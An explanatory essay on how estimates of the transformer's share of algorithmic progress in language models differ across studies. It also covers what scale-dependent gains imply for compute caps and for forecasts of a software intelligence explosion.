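The 23% and 72% shares come from different gains and different totals, compared on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues compare a 9.6× gain, estimated from published results, with a total of about 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues compare a 352× gain, extrapolated from training experiments, with a total of 3,360×. Swapping the totals would change the shares to about 28% and 59%, so most of the gap comes from the different gains.

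### The same gains over different totals

Each share in the table is the base-10 logarithm of the gain (0.982 for 9.6× and 2.547 for 352×) divided by the logarithm of the total. The last two rows add 6 to the logarithm of the total because they multiply the total by a million, roughly the growth in physical training compute between 2014 and 2023.

| Total | Logarithm | Share of a 9.6× gain | Share of a 352× gain |
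|---|---|---|---|
| 3,360× (algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues) | 3.526 | 0.982 / 3.526 = 28% | 2.547 / 3.526 = 72% |
| 22,000× (algorithms, Ho and colleagues) | 4.342 | 0.982 / 4.342 = 23% | 2.547 / 4.342 = 59% |
| 3.36 billion× (the first total with compute) | 9.526 | 0.982 / 9.526 = 10% | 2.547 / 9.526 = 27% |
| 22 billion× (the second total with compute) | 10.342 | 0.982 / 10.342 = 9.5% | 2.547 / 10.342 = 25% |

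Only the 23% and the 72% are the teams' own results. The other six percentages are recalculations from their figures.

The transformer's share is 2.6 times as large with the 352× gain as with the 9.6× gain, whichever total is used. Replacing the 22,000× total with 3,360× makes the share only 1.2 times as large. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the transformer's gain rather than the total.

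The 59% has a fairly natural meaning, because Gundlach and colleagues set out to account for the 22,000×. If that total is right, the transformer explains 59% of it, the other advances in their study explain 23%, and nearly a fifth remains unexplained. But the 59% is less secure than either published share because it combines a gain from one study with a total from another, so errors in converting loss into compute don't largely cancel as they would within a single study.

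The last two rows show the transformer's share of all progress. Even the 352× gain is only about a quarter of that total. The calculation excludes any growth in compute that was due to the transformer, though some of it probably was.

### Why separate gains do not multiply

Log shares add up to 100% only if the separate gains multiply to the total, and in the controlled experiment they did not. Moving from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, the version resembling the 2017 design, gave a gain of about 6×. The gains from the four later refinements, measured one at a time, multiply to 3.55×. If all these gains multiplied, the Modern Transformer would be 21.7× ahead of the LSTM, but its measured lead was 7.9×.

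Dividing the logarithm of each separate gain by the logarithm of 7.9 gives the change of architecture 88% of the credit and the refinements 61%, for a total of 149%. The excess comes entirely from the refinements, whose separate gains multiply to 3.55× but whose combined gain was 1.33×. Moving the normalisation step gave 1.87× by itself, more than all four refinements gave together.

In an analogy from Gundlach and colleagues, a Ford Model T engine may run far worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the surrounding parts do not suit it. Comparing that hybrid with an ordinary modern car would exaggerate how much engines have improved. Fitting a Model T gearbox instead would exaggerate the improvement in gearboxes, and adding the two results would count some of the lost performance twice.

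The team measured each refinement by putting one old component at a time into a Modern Transformer. The Retro Transformer has all four old components together, and they may suit one another better. To divide the measured 1.33× among the refinements, the team scales down the logarithms of their separate gains by the same factor. The 1.44× from rotary position codes, for example, becomes about 1.09×. Other conventions are possible. A Shapley value would average each refinement's contribution over all 24 orders of adoption, but it would require training all 16 combinations of old and new components.

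Part of the mismatch may come from how the gains were measured. The single-component gains come from individual training runs, while the 1.33× comes from curves fitted to many runs. In individual runs, the Modern Transformer is 2.7× ahead of the Retro Transformer, which is much closer to the predicted 3.55×. The refinements therefore interact fairly mildly when all the gains are measured from individual runs.

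How the refinements are counted makes only a moderate difference to the transformer's share. Counting them at 2.7× would raise the team's total for 2023 from 3,360× to about 6,900× and lower the transformer's share from 72% to 66%. Counting them at the full 3.55× would raise the total to about 9,000× and lower the share to 64%.

### Changing the first or last year

Ho and colleagues extrapolate their total from 2014. At their pooled rate, with the compute requirement halving every 7.5 months, a different starting year gives a different share for the same 9.6× gain:

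| Starting year | Total gain to 2023 | Transformer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 200,000× | 19% |
| 2014 | 22,000× | 23% |
| 2015 | 7,100× | 25% |
| 2017 | 780× | 34% |

Gundlach and colleagues compare their total with estimates for 2012 to 2023, but nearly all the improvements in it date from 2017 or later. They start from an LSTM of a kind that would have been available in 2012, trained with settings from 2017, so the total leaves out most of what researchers learned about recurrent networks between those years. If both studies cover 2017 to 2023, the shares are 34% and 72%, closer together than the published figures.

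Estimating the share for progress since 2015 requires adding the two years that the controlled experiment omits. At the pace Ho and colleagues estimate, those years would add a gain of about 9× and reduce the transformer's share to 57%. That pace is especially uncertain before 2017.

Moving the last year has a similar effect. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that software, meaning algorithms and data together, now improves about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. The guess includes training after pre-training, so it covers more than either study. Adding two years at these rates, and leaving the transformer's own gain unchanged, gives:

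| Yearly gain after 2023 | Share of a 352× gain in 3,360× | Share of a 9.6× gain in 22,000× |
|---|---|---|
| No later years included | 72% | 23% |
| 2× | 62% | 20% |
| 10× | 46% | 15% |
| 50× | 37% | 13% |

The first version of the controlled study also extended the total to 2025, which lowered the transformer's share only from 74% to 68%. The extension applies the same advances to larger training budgets, without adding new inventions, and makes the total about three times as large. Most of the increase comes from the better division of compute between parameters and text.

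The 352× figure compares an LSTM whose developers divide compute in the best way with a transformer whose developers follow the mistaken advice of 2020. If the transformer's developers also divide compute in the best way, its gain is 1,309× and its share of the 3,360× total is 88%. The 88% is a reasonable figure for what the architecture can do, while the 72% follows the order in which developers actually made the two changes.

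### Progress against an old method and against a recent one

Suppose a company trains a new mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same recipe and increasing only the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the compute-equivalent gain of these models over LSTMs would grow by about 63% a year. The gain over dense transformers, which have no separate experts, would stay at 2×, so against that baseline there would be no algorithmic progress.

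The 63% follows from the different slopes of the loss curves. The gain of the Retro Transformer over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.33, where C is the transformer's training compute. The compute of notable models grew about 4.2-fold a year, so the gain grew by a factor of about 4.2^0.33, or 1.6, a year. The gap between the two curves widens as compute increases, although the curves themselves stay fixed.

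The answer changes again if the baseline is a transformer with the old balance between parameters and training text. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the gain over that baseline would grow by roughly 15% a year soon after the old and new rules for that balance diverge, and by roughly 50% a year at much larger compute budgets.

These rates are all valid, but they measure different things. A forecast that models' advantage over LSTMs will keep growing by 63% a year could be correct every year, even if nobody improves on current methods.

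The conclusion can also depend on whether a given budget is assigned to the older or the newer method. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP at 20×, less than the 32× they expect from a decade of hardware improvement. Forethought derives 155× at the same budget from their study. The choice of method may explain part of the difference. On the revised curves, the Retro Transformer is about 22× ahead if the LSTM has 10¹⁸ FLOP, but about 62× ahead if the transformer does. Whether developers with small budgets gained more from algorithms or from hardware is therefore less clear than the 20× suggests.

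### What happens if compute stops growing

Gundlach and colleagues dispute the assumption, made in many forecasts of AI progress, that training becomes more efficient at a steady exponential rate whatever happens to compute. If most past gains came from innovations that work better at larger scale, shortages of energy or chips, or legal limits on training, could slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute.

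The size of this effect also depends on the reference algorithm. In the example of the company with a fixed recipe, freezing compute ends the 63% yearly growth measured against LSTMs. Measured against dense transformers, there was no such growth, so the company loses only the benefit of larger compute budgets. Its models are equally good whichever baseline is used. It would be a mistake to remove the growth in compute from a forecast but keep the 63%, because that also depended on growing compute.

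Researchers may also need compute to find good algorithms. The transformer's advantage was modest in the smallest models, and an innovation whose benefit grows even faster with scale could look worse than the existing method in a small test, so researchers might discard it.

Josephson makes a similar argument about restrictions on chip exports, using the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million processor-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, compared with 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. It did so with better algorithms, but Josephson classifies the most important ones as compute-dependent. The example shows that a developer can make a great deal of progress with a tenth of a rival's processor time, though it is little evidence of what a developer could do with a thousandth.

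Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had earlier objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress had not slowed as frontier training runs became rarer. Josephson replies that experiments now considered small at leading companies use dozens or hundreds of advanced processors. Such experiments may be large enough to show an advantage that grows with scale.

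### Pools of undiscovered algorithms

In Forethought's notes of August 2026, Tillman compares two pictures of research. In one, researchers draw improvements from a single pool, and each improvement is worth the same at any scale. In the other, larger training budgets open new pools of improvements. These improvements are easy to overlook while budgets are small, and become obvious once their advantage is too large to offset by carefully tuning the old method. A later discovery may also be worth more when it arrives, because developers can immediately apply it to larger runs.

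Under the second picture, progress at constant compute could be slower than earlier estimates implied. Efficiency doubled about every 13 months at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with every 7 months as compute grew, and even the slower rate is mostly due to the transformer. The advances that the controlled study treats as independent of scale are worth only 2.6×, which over the eight years from 2017 to 2025 would be one doubling about every six years.

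Yet Tillman thinks the same picture could justify a higher forecast. If each level of compute makes different algorithms usable, past progress is a weaker guide to future progress. Researchers with training budgets of 10³² FLOP might find many improvements that do not work at 10²⁷ FLOP. How likely this is is hard to judge, because researchers have evidence of large scale-dependent gains for only a few innovations, such as the transformer and mixture-of-experts models.

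The argument affects proposals to limit AI development. One proposed international agreement would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. It assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and therefore also recommends restrictions on algorithmic research. The assumed rate makes a large difference after five years:

| Rate of progress under the cap | Reduction in compute needed after five years |
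|---|---|
| Threefold each year | 243× |
| Doubling every 13 months | about 25× |
| 2.6× every eight years | about 1.8× |

If the lower rates are right, a cap is more effective on its own, and the case for restricting research is weaker. But the lower two rates come from a study of pre-training that leaves out better training text, reasoning training and other later methods, which developers could keep improving under a cap. Tillman suspects reasoning training also depends on scale, since a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce its successes, but acknowledges the evidence is inconclusive.

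The implication is less favourable for proposals that would slow research while letting compute grow. *AI 2040*, which Tillman discusses, would allow training runs to grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Tillman argues that this growth would make important algorithms increasingly hard to miss. If nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a bad implementation might have been 100× better than an LSTM instead of 1,000×, and researchers would have noticed.

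### How often companies measure progress

In November 2026, Davidson examined what scale dependence means for a software intelligence explosion. This is a hypothetical acceleration in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms rapidly, without much additional hardware. In many models of the process, the outcome depends on a quantity called r:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to research

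If r is above 1, each round of improvement makes the next one faster, but if it is below 1, diminishing returns make the process fade. Estimates of r use the efficiency gains of recent years, when compute was growing. If larger training runs inflated those gains, the estimates are too high for a period in which compute stays roughly constant.

Davidson agrees with this objection but expects the correction to be small. In an example with invented numbers, a company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3×. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5×.

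On a logarithmic scale, the second gain is about a quarter smaller than the first, and r falls by the same proportion, which could take it from 1.2 to 0.9.

Frequent measurement makes the inflation smaller. Suppose that compute triples each year and a company discovers an algorithm whose advantage grows as C^0.33, like the transformer's over the LSTM. The growth in compute inflates the gain by 44% if the company measures it after a year, but by about 9% if it measures after three months. Once the new algorithm becomes part of the reference, its advantage over the older one no longer counts as new progress. A comparison with LSTMs that runs from 2017 to 2025, with compute growing 4.2-fold a year, inflates the transformer's gain by a factor of about 44.

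Davidson can accept that the historical estimates are much too high and still think that companies' recent internal figures are nearly right. But this view relies on a guess about how companies calculate those figures. Companies could settle the matter by publishing how well their new algorithms perform with the previous year's compute.

Small corrections matter if r is close to the threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI distinguishes between AI systems becoming able to do more kinds of research and becoming efficient enough to do more work per unit of compute, both of which are required. He finds that capability is probably improving fast enough, while efficiency is improving at close to the minimum rate needed. An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency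 improves accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs.

### Why the pace is so poorly understood

The error ranges on the estimates of yearly software progress that Epoch AI collected in February 2026 run from 1.1× to 300×. Anson Ho attributes this first to limited data. Companies rarely disclose training compute, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so trends are often estimated from a handful of models. In one extreme case, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that pair implies a fivefold gain each month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

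A rate of 10× a year also seems too high for the visible changes in design. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate it should be about a million times as efficient. It has a mixture-of-experts design and different forms of attention and position encoding, but Ho doubts that such changes can explain so large a gain.

Scale dependence is one possible explanation for the rest. The first version of the controlled study implies a gain of about 2.2× a year, which helps explain fast measured progress without a stream of new inventions. That rate is still far below 10×, and Ho is wary of relying on one study that extrapolates over five orders of magnitude.

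The other candidate is better data, especially text written by other models. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. That reduction is partly an artefact, because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. The reduction also does not show how a developer could surpass the best existing model, which is what effective compute is supposed to measure.

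Ho suspects that data and scale dependence both matter, and points out that models improved during the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Better data explain this more easily than scale dependence does. Kaplan later disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which fits the same pattern, although we can't tell from it how quickly the company's compute was growing.

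These uncertainties push estimates of r in opposite directions. Earlier estimates assumed progress of about 3× a year. Replacing that with 10× roughly doubles r, because the logarithm of 10 is about twice that of 3. Removing the gains that depended on growing compute could undo most of the increase, if the slowdown from a 7-month to a 13-month doubling time is a fair guide. Ho calls the net effect unclear but leans towards thinking limited compute would prevent an explosion. Better data might avoid that limit, since a company could improve its training tasks without larger training runs.
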